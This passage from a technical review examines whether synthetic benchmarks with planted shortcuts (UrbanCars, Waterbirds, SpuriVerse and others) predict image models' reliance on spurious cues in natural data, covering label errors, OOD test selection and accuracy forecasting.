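The controls vary the models and the images but take the labels as given. In the X-ray task there are only two answers, "finding" and "no finding", so a model that disagrees with a wrong label is right about the patient. If a model's true accuracy is a, it scores 1 − a on wrongly labelled images. On the probit scale,

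$$\Phi^{-1}(1-a)=-\Phi^{-1}(a)$$

so these images put the models on a perfectly falling line, as long as they are no harder than the others. Models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 20% and 10%. With ten classes and evenly spread mistakes, the same models would score 2.2% and 1.1%. The line still falls, but the difference is so small that correctly labelled images would easily outweigh it.

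The X-ray labels contain errors because software produced them from radiologists' written reports. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains that the software applies "No Finding" only if the report's summary mentions no abnormality. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand. The software had marked about 68 of them "No Finding", and the radiologist agreed on only 26 of those.

That sample was deliberately chosen to include a lot of disease, which makes the label look less accurate than it usually is. The figures imply that the software wrongly applied "No Finding" to about 6% of reports with a finding and failed to apply it to about 13% of reports without one. At the same rates, about 9% of the labels in the OOD test set would be wrong. This estimate is rough because only 30 of the reports were truly free of findings, and it leaves out cases where the report itself was wrong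 about the X-ray.

A 9% rate of label errors could be enough to produce an inverse line. Suppose strong and weak models give different answers on a quarter of the X-rays and the same answers on the rest. Strong models would then score worse on about 2% of the test set, because the labels there are wrong, and better on about 23%. Dropping that 23% would leave a subset with an inverse line. It would contain 77% of the test set, which is the same share that 55,000 X-rays make up.

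Hospitals can also differ in what they call abnormal. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) trained models on four large X-ray datasets and tested each model on the others. The models did well on some conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and very unevenly on others. For "infiltration", the results were inverted between an American dataset and a Spanish one. Cohen and colleagues argued that the meaning of the labels had changed more than the images. If so, a model that learned the training hospitals' labeling conventions more faithfully would disagree more often with a new hospital's labels, and its accuracy there would fall even if it used no shortcut.

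The OODSelect models learned from several such conventions at once. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how rule-based software labelled the American collections and a neural network labelled the Spanish reports. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of the images for their study and often disagreed with the public labels.

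Changing the labels alone can reverse a ranking of models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports 1,428 ImageNet test images for which people agreed on a different label from the official one. With the official labels, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models on these images and the small ResNet-18 ranked last. With the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first.

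The size of this reversal may be exaggerated, because Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag suspect labels and propose replacements, which favours similar networks. Their result also shows that wrong test labels can either raise or lower strong models' scores. The test errors probably resembled errors in ImageNet's training data, so strong models had learned to reproduce them and scored higher as a result. Errors that models could not have learned in training would lower strong models' scores. Sanyal and colleagues also produced falling lines, but with wrong labels in the training data.

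Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the falling line on Terra Incognita, which has ten classes and whose selected images are visibly different from the rest. Teney and colleagues also found falling lines on Camelyon17 without selecting images. For the X-rays, wrong labels and shortcuts both remain possible explanations. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that could tell which dataset an X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy, so the images contain cues that a diagnostic model could misuse. Radiologists could relabel a sample of the selected X-rays. If the line still fell with the new labels, label errors would not be the cause.

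These alternatives favour the more cautious wording in Salaudeen and colleagues' conference abstract, that the rising line "can be" an artifact of combining different images. In the preprint, they wrote that it "is often an artifact".

### Models that never trained on the ID data

Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. Across these models, ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images rose together on every image dataset. The weakest correlations were 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

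Salaudeen and colleagues do not interpret this as robustness. Neither the ID images nor the selected ones come from the source these models trained on, so the comparison is between two OOD tests. However, many of the datasets are public, so the models may have seen all of the images in training, in which case neither test is OOD.

Wrong labels remain a possible explanation despite the rising line. Zero-shot models may be poor at reading X-rays and differ mainly in how often they give the more common answer, in which case their scores on the two sets would rise together whether or not the labels were accurate. The line would count against wrong labels if the higher-scoring models were better at reading X-rays, since they should then disagree with those labels more often.

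Other tests show that zero-shot models do rely on shortcuts. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions do better. But it also found more than 220 failure cases, some caused by spurious visual cues and others by ambiguous words or by text in the image.

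Natural tests can also make a shortcut look more harmful than it is. CounterAnimals is a set of unedited animal photographs whose makers chose the backgrounds to mislead CLIP. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced the drop in accuracy mainly to other differences between the photographs, such as viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that background reliance cannot explain the whole drop. Validating a synthetic background test against CounterAnimals would therefore mean comparing it partly with a test of viewpoint.

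### Checking OOD scores against known shortcuts

Researchers can check a natural test by measuring how much each model relies on known shortcuts and seeing whether the models that rely on them less score higher on the test. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, did this for question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage of text.

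One study tested ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, for reliance on five shortcuts documented in earlier research. One shortcut is to pick an answer close to words that also appear in the question. For each shortcut, the study divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group. It then used Kendall correlation to compare the resulting ranking of models with their rankings by accuracy on five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets and on SQuAD itself. A correlation of 1 means that a test ranks the models exactly by how little they rely on shortcuts.

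| Test | Agreement with low shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (OOD) | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA (OOD) | 0.76 |
| NewsQA (OOD) | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA (OOD) | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions (OOD) | 0.09 |

Accuracy on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions was much less informative than in-distribution accuracy. The correlation of 0.09 for NaturalQuestions means that it ranked about 55% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. T5-Large, the top model on NaturalQuestions, lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when the shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

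The differences at the top of the table are less certain. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the gap between TriviaQA and SQuAD amounts to two or three of them. Ranking the models by their published average losses gives nearly equal values for TriviaQA (0.78) and SQuAD (0.76), while SearchQA (0.18) and NaturalQuestions (0.11) remain much lower.

Štefánik and colleagues suspected that the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, in which case relying on those shortcuts would raise a model's score on both tests. They trained the same kind of model on each dataset, measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts, and found that the datasets do share shortcuts. The average loss was 3.17% after training on SQuAD, about the same after training on NaturalQuestions, and roughly 15–16% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA.

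However, shared shortcuts do not explain which datasets make good tests. TriviaQA was the best test even though training on it produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues think unusual formatting may explain why the other two tests were weak, since SearchQA divides its text with special separators and NaturalQuestions contains references within the text. A model's score on these datasets may depend largely on how well it handles the format. The study covers only five known shortcuts in text, but it shows that researchers cannot assume a dataset tests for shortcuts just because it comes from a different source.

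### Forecasting accuracy without labels

Developers who have no labels for their new data sometimes estimate a model's accuracy from its behaviour. One method, ATC, counts how many of the model's answers have confidence above a threshold set on in-distribution data. Another measures how often different models agree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets with 1,444 models in *ODP-Bench*. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the models' true accuracies.

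| Dataset | Average of ten methods | ATC | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (distortions) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

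The methods did worst on the last three datasets, where the test images come from a group that contradicts a strong correlation in the training data. Forecasts worked well on NICO++, so a new background alone was not the problem. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong about these groups. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond, and a forecast based on confidence then treats that prediction as probably correct.

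Some of the failure comes from the test groups, which each contain only one correct label, while several methods are designed for a mixture. COT, for example, compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the mix of labels in the ID data. On a test set of only waterbirds, a perfect model would predict a single label, and COT would rate it as badly wrong. COT's correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

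Yu and colleagues checked this by applying five methods that don't need a mixture to each class of PACS separately. Their average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The same five methods average only 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert, so having a single label doesn't fully explain the lower correlations. This suggests that spurious correlations play a role, although PACS differs from the other three datasets in other ways too.

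### When synthetic and natural scores disagree

A natural test that leaves a shortcut intact, as ImageNetV2 probably does, can make a good synthetic test look useless. To see by how much, let R be a model's true reliance on a shortcut, S its synthetic score and N its natural robustness, with all three scored so that higher means less reliance or more robustness. If S and N have nothing in common except R, then

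$$r_{SN}=r_{SR}\times r_{RN}$$

The correlation is 0.18 when an excellent synthetic test (0.9) is paired with a natural test that barely reflects the shortcut (0.2), and also when the synthetic test is poor (0.2) and the natural one is excellent (0.9). We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone which test is at fault. If both are poor (0.2), it drops to 0.04.

This weakens the case against synthetic tests but isn't evidence for them. Researchers collecting natural images to get that evidence should choose them by the cue itself, such as an unusual background. OODSelect's subsets would be unsuitable because its search picks images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. On those images, any synthetic score that improves with ID accuracy would tend to look like a bad predictor, even if it measured the shortcut perfectly.

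## Do planted shortcuts resemble the ones models learn from real data?

Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on the same kinds of cues that researchers plant, such as backgrounds and nearby objects. But planted cues are few, easy to name and almost perfectly correlated with the label. The cues researchers have found in real data vary in strength from class to class, and many are genuine evidence for another class. Researchers study the resemblance by looking for the same failures in models trained on unaltered data.

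### Two planted cues and one that came with the data

Li and colleagues studied both kinds of shortcut together. In UrbanCars, the background and the second object match the car independently of each other, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the training images, or about 20 of 8,000. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM gave these results:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 97.6% |
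| Only the background misleads | 82.3% |
| Only the second object misleads | 86.4% |
| Both mislead | 28.4% |

Making either cue misleading on its own lowers accuracy by 15.3 or 11.2 points, but making both misleading lowers it by 69.2 points, because when only one is misleading, the other still points to the right answer. A test that changes one cue at a time can therefore greatly understate a network's reliance on shortcuts.

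ImageNet-W tests whether models rely on the lettering in ImageNet's carton pictures, a shortcut that nobody planted. Adding the lettering to test pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, compared with an average of 10.7 points across a range of models. CLIP models also use the lettering, which raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight more correct answers on the 50 test pictures in that class. Li and colleagues found similar lettering on carton pictures in LAION, the collection of web images used to train some CLIP models.

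The overall drop is a less reliable measure of this shortcut than the gain on cartons. Li and colleagues chose their wording partly because it had a large effect. ResNet-50 lost only 6.1 points with a different Chinese phrase and 6.4 with the English word "shortcut". One CLIP model lost 4.4 points overall, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points. The lettering may have made those pictures harder to recognize, since the model was not mistaking them for cartons.

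### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

On UrbanCars, a mitigation method given information about only one of the two cues tends to make the network rely more on the other. The table shows how many points of accuracy group DRO lost when each cue was misleading, depending on which cues it had labels for.

| Labels available | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
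| None (ERM) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Giving more weight to cars on unusual backgrounds makes the background less useful to the network, but the second object still matches the label 95% of the time.

Methods that work without labels have a similar problem. Some infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a briefly trained network, and the shortcut they infer depends on how long that network has trained. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of images and the second object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

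Li and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They retrained its final layer on pictures with one kind of cue altered. In the next table, lower numbers mean less reliance on the cue.

| Pictures used for retraining | Gain on cartons from lettering | Background gap | Loss on stylized pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 5.2 | 69.4 |
| Altered textures | 36 | 5.7 | 64.0 |
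| Altered backgrounds | 36 | 4.7 | 68.4 |
| Added lettering | 14 | 5.3 | 69.3 |

Each alteration reduced reliance on its own cue and increased reliance on at least one other. Reliance on the lettering may have increased because both style transfer and background replacement leave it visible on the carton. But the increases are small. The six-point increase on cartons is three pictures out of 50, and the background gap never grew by more than half a point. The ImageNet evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars.

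Even so, the agreement supports using synthetic tests. UrbanCars has two artificial cues and two classes, yet it reproduces a side effect that also appears in networks trained on a large collection of web photographs. Developers can therefore use planted data to identify methods that may have this side effect. However, whether the training data were planted or ordinary, Li and colleagues measured the shortcuts mainly with edited test images, so the agreement does not show how often the shortcuts cause errors on unedited ones.

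UrbanCars was not a good guide to which methods reduce background reliance on ImageNet. Li and colleagues published results on both for nine general-purpose methods that trained the whole network. The methods' rankings by loss from misleading backgrounds on UrbanCars and by background gap on ImageNet-9 had a correlation of −0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine methods. Some methods also lost up to 11 points of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which could have widened their gaps for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

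### Fewer shortcuts, but little gain on natural images

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method for handling several known shortcuts at once. It trains one final layer on ordinary images and one on each kind of altered image. Another layer estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drop in accuracy when both cues mislead shrank from 69.2 points to 5.9.

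They also tested the method on several ImageNet variants, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images.

| Test | ResNet-50 | With the ensemble | Transformer | With the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from lettering | 25.4 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Background gap | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetV2 accuracy | 63.5% | 63.3% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| ObjectNet accuracy | 36.1% | 36.7% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
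| ImageNet-A accuracy | 0.02% | 0.12% | 35.8% | 36.9% |

The ResNet-50's accuracy loss from lettering fell by three quarters, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet changed by less than a point. The largest gain on unedited photographs was the transformer's 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, where a larger version lost 0.4 points.

The large improvement in synthetic scores brought almost no improvement on natural images. These three shortcuts may cause few of the errors on the natural test sets, which presumably contain very little Chinese lettering. The ensemble may also have learned to handle the particular alterations it trained on, which resemble those in the synthetic tests, without relying less on shortcuts in general. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

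### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

To learn which shortcuts ordinary training produces, researchers can start from a trained network and work out what it responds to. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the features of such networks are easier for people to interpret. A feature here is one of the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The importance of feature j for class i is

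$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the feature's average value over training images that the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that the final layer gives it.

Singla and Feizi examined the five most important features for each of 232 classes. They showed five crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and asked whether the feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were not part of the main object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. One such feature is fingers, which often appear in pictures of sticking plasters.

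Singla and Feizi then added noise to the regions the features had highlighted and tested ordinary networks. For drakes, noise in any of the spurious regions reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird's core features reduced it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, noise in spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much overall as noise in core ones. These networks had learned their cues from ordinary photographs, and the test altered only the images.

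Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found a way to test the cues without editing any images. They examined 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature and judged 630 to be spurious, spread over 357 classes. They then scored each image by how strongly it shows its class's spurious cues:

$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

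Here S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, and rᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for image x. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from images of the same class, so an otter in water scores higher than an otter on land.

The researchers compared accuracy on the ten validation images in each class that scored highest for the cue and the ten that scored lowest. All 89 models did 10 to 30% worse on the low-scoring images. This is good evidence that shortcuts like the planted ones matter on real photographs, although the ranking does not control for other differences between images. For example, an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or further from the camera.

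The variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models, and the gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Models trained on the same pictures apparently learn much the same shortcuts. This could help explain why synthetic scores often fail to predict which model is more robust, since shared shortcuts don't distinguish one model from another.

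A remedy that works on planted shortcuts also worked on natural ones. Wang and colleagues adjusted the final layers of five networks using the 100 training images from each affected class that contained the least of the cue. The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. As on Waterbirds, the networks seem to have learned useful features of the object but given them too little weight.

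### When a cue belongs to another class

In Waterbirds, neither water nor forest is a class, so a network can ignore the background without losing anything it needs. But Wang and colleagues report that 63.8% of the spurious features they found in ImageNet were core features of another class. Flowers, for example, are a spurious cue for monarch butterflies but an essential part of a daisy. A method that made the network ignore flowers altogether would make it worse at recognizing daisies.

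This overlap also produces errors that standard planted benchmarks do not test for. In 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. For the "car wheel" class, the cue is the body of a car, and models were 54.2% less accurate on images rich in that cue, presumably because they answered with a type of car instead.

Many of these answers are not really mistakes. In the five classes where the cue did the most harm, 80% of the images with the most of the cue contained objects from more than one ImageNet class, compared with 8% of those with the least. If a picture labeled "car wheel" shows a whole car, "car" is also a correct answer. The builders of a benchmark with planted shortcuts know the correct answer, so they don't face this ambiguity.

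### CLIP and animals in unusual places

For web-trained models, the best-known natural test of background reliance is CounterAnimal. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it from wildlife photographs on iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 animals, the easy set shows the animal on the background where one CLIP model did best, and the hard set shows it on the background where the same model did worst. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

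Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard set. These are some of the 2024 results:

| CLIP network and training data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the backgrounds) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger), LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B (filtered for quality) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

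Wang and colleagues concluded that larger networks and cleaner data help, but that more data alone does not. When both train on LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 has a smaller gap in percentage points than ViT-B/16, but almost all of that difference is what would be expected from its higher accuracy. On the logit scale, the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.86 for ViT-L/14 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. Filtering the data lowers the logit gap to 0.74, which is a clearer improvement.

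ImageNet-trained networks lost less accuracy than CLIP between the two sets, although CLIP has higher effective robustness on most ImageNet variants. But the test set was built from a CLIP model's failures, and such a set tends to be hardest for similar models, so this result doesn't show that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that a CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. Using heatmaps and outlines of the animals, the researchers attributed 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% of those on the hard set to the background. These errors would account for only about 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point gap. This estimate may be too low, because a background can influence an answer even when the heatmap mostly covers the animal.

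Synthetic backgrounds had a larger effect. The same paper introduced COVAR, for which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens. The CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of it could come from flaws in the generated images or from settings that rarely occur in photographs.

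Removing the background has also worked better on synthetic tests than on CounterAnimal, where backgrounds explain only part of the drop in accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that cuts out the object before classifying it. When it selected the right object, the method reached 100% accuracy on UrbanCars and nearly that on Waterbirds and on ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds.

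### Tracing real errors in vision-language models

Instead of starting with a suspected cue, researchers can start with a model's errors. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had answered incorrectly. They narrowed these down in several steps:

1. GPT-4o examined each error and proposed misleading cues. It attributed 1,717 of the errors to such cues.
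2. People reviewed these cases and accepted 194. In one typical case, a person carries an umbrella in the sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.
3. For each accepted case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. Three models answered the question for each picture. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

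The result was SpuriVerse, a set of 124 cues, each with one real picture and ten generated ones. These confirmed cases make up about 1% of the original errors. The true share could be higher, since a case had to pass every step. But a case could fairly easily pass the last step by chance, because a 30-point drop is only three pictures out of ten. If a model were right 60% of the time with or without the cue, it would show such a drop in about 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would show it in about a third. Some of the 124 cues may therefore be false alarms, despite the human review.

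In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the real pictures, the generated ones and a random sample of ordinary questions. Their results include:

| Model | Real pictures with cues | Generated pictures with cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
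| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than random guessing on the real pictures, partly because the questions were chosen from ones GPT-4o had failed on and so favour errors that models share. All of these models are now well behind the state of the art.

The published scores can also be used to check whether accuracy on synthetic images predicts accuracy on real ones. GPT-4o needs to be left out because its errors determined the selection. Across the other 14 models, accuracy on the synthetic images correlates with accuracy on the real ones at 0.69. With accuracy on ordinary questions held constant, the correlation is 0.71, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.91. Including GPT-4o lowers the first correlation from 0.69 to 0.47.

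This is one of the better results for synthetic tests, because the generated pictures provide information that ordinary accuracy does not. However, they show the same cues as the real pictures and are paired with the same questions. It would be harder to get that information from a benchmark designed without knowing which cues cause errors.

### Training on generated examples

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the cues and tested them on cues not used in fine-tuning. The table gives their accuracies in that order.

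| Fine-tuning data | Real pictures, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 35.2% | 73.4% / 81.2% |
| Real pictures with misleading cues | 59.2% / 45.6% | 66.5% / 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% / 78.4% | 56.8% / 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% / 64.8% | 64.7% / 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on real pictures with unfamiliar cues, though each test used only about 25 such pictures. It worked better than fine-tuning on real pictures, perhaps because there were ten times as many generated ones. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points.

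Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had partly depended on shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because the prominent cue always pointed to a wrong answer in the generated training pictures. In ordinary pictures, the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain somewhat, which fits either explanation.

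Prompting GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues raised its accuracy on the real pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still barely better than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about 2 points.

### A stress test from November 2026

Newer models still fail on images selected to confuse them. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds a second object, a new setting or an unusual attribute, and an image generator draws the scene. An object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The method keeps the image that most confuses a ResNet-50 or, for questions about pictures, the vision-language model Gemma 4 12B. It can then repeat the process to add more details.

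Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and 23% on questions about pictures. The question test covered eight vision-language models from families including Qwen, Gemma and Muse. Images chosen to cause errors in one model also caused errors in the others, which is consistent with the finding that ImageNet models share many shortcuts.

The method deliberately keeps the hardest images, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in use. After three rounds, an image might show a dragonfly perched on a teacup among tiny orbiting planets. Sivakumar and colleagues found that, on the same classes, models averaged 22.6% accuracy on the generated images and 27.1% on ImageNet-A. The generated images are therefore harder, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting natural robustness.

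### What planted benchmarks leave out

Planted benchmarks usually contain one or two strong cues, while real data may contain many weak ones. Suppose 101 independent cues each match a two-way label 60% of the time. A classifier that takes their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Reversing one cue lowers its accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so testing any single cue would show almost no effect. If all the cues became uninformative at a new hospital, accuracy would fall to 50%.

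Benchmark builders can also plant only the cues they have thought of. ImageNet appeared in 2009, but the lettering on cartons went unreported until 2022, perhaps because it overlaps the carton, so a heatmap looks much the same whichever of the two it highlights. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. In CelebA, researchers had concentrated on gender, but Wang and colleagues found features that linked hair colour with skin colour.

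Planted shortcuts also differ from natural ones in the kinds of cue they use. Most photograph benchmarks with planted shortcuts use backgrounds. In SpuriVerse, 37% of the cues were the most eye-catching thing in the picture and 33% were objects that often appear together. UrbanCars includes co-occurring objects, but Waterbirds includes neither kind of cue.

Planted correlations tend to be nearly perfect in training and absent or reversed in testing. The training correlation is 95% in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into a planted benchmark with a 100% correlation, so one animal might appear only on snow and the other only on grass. Nothing in the training images then shows whether the animal or the background determines the label.

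Cues in ordinary photographs can have any strength, and methods may perform differently on weaker ones. Park and colleagues found that classifiers relied less on a weaker cue, and in the hospital X-ray experiments the best method's lead over ERM almost vanished as the planted cue weakened. A method's success at a cue strength of 95% is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help at 70%, where ERM may rely on the cue much less.
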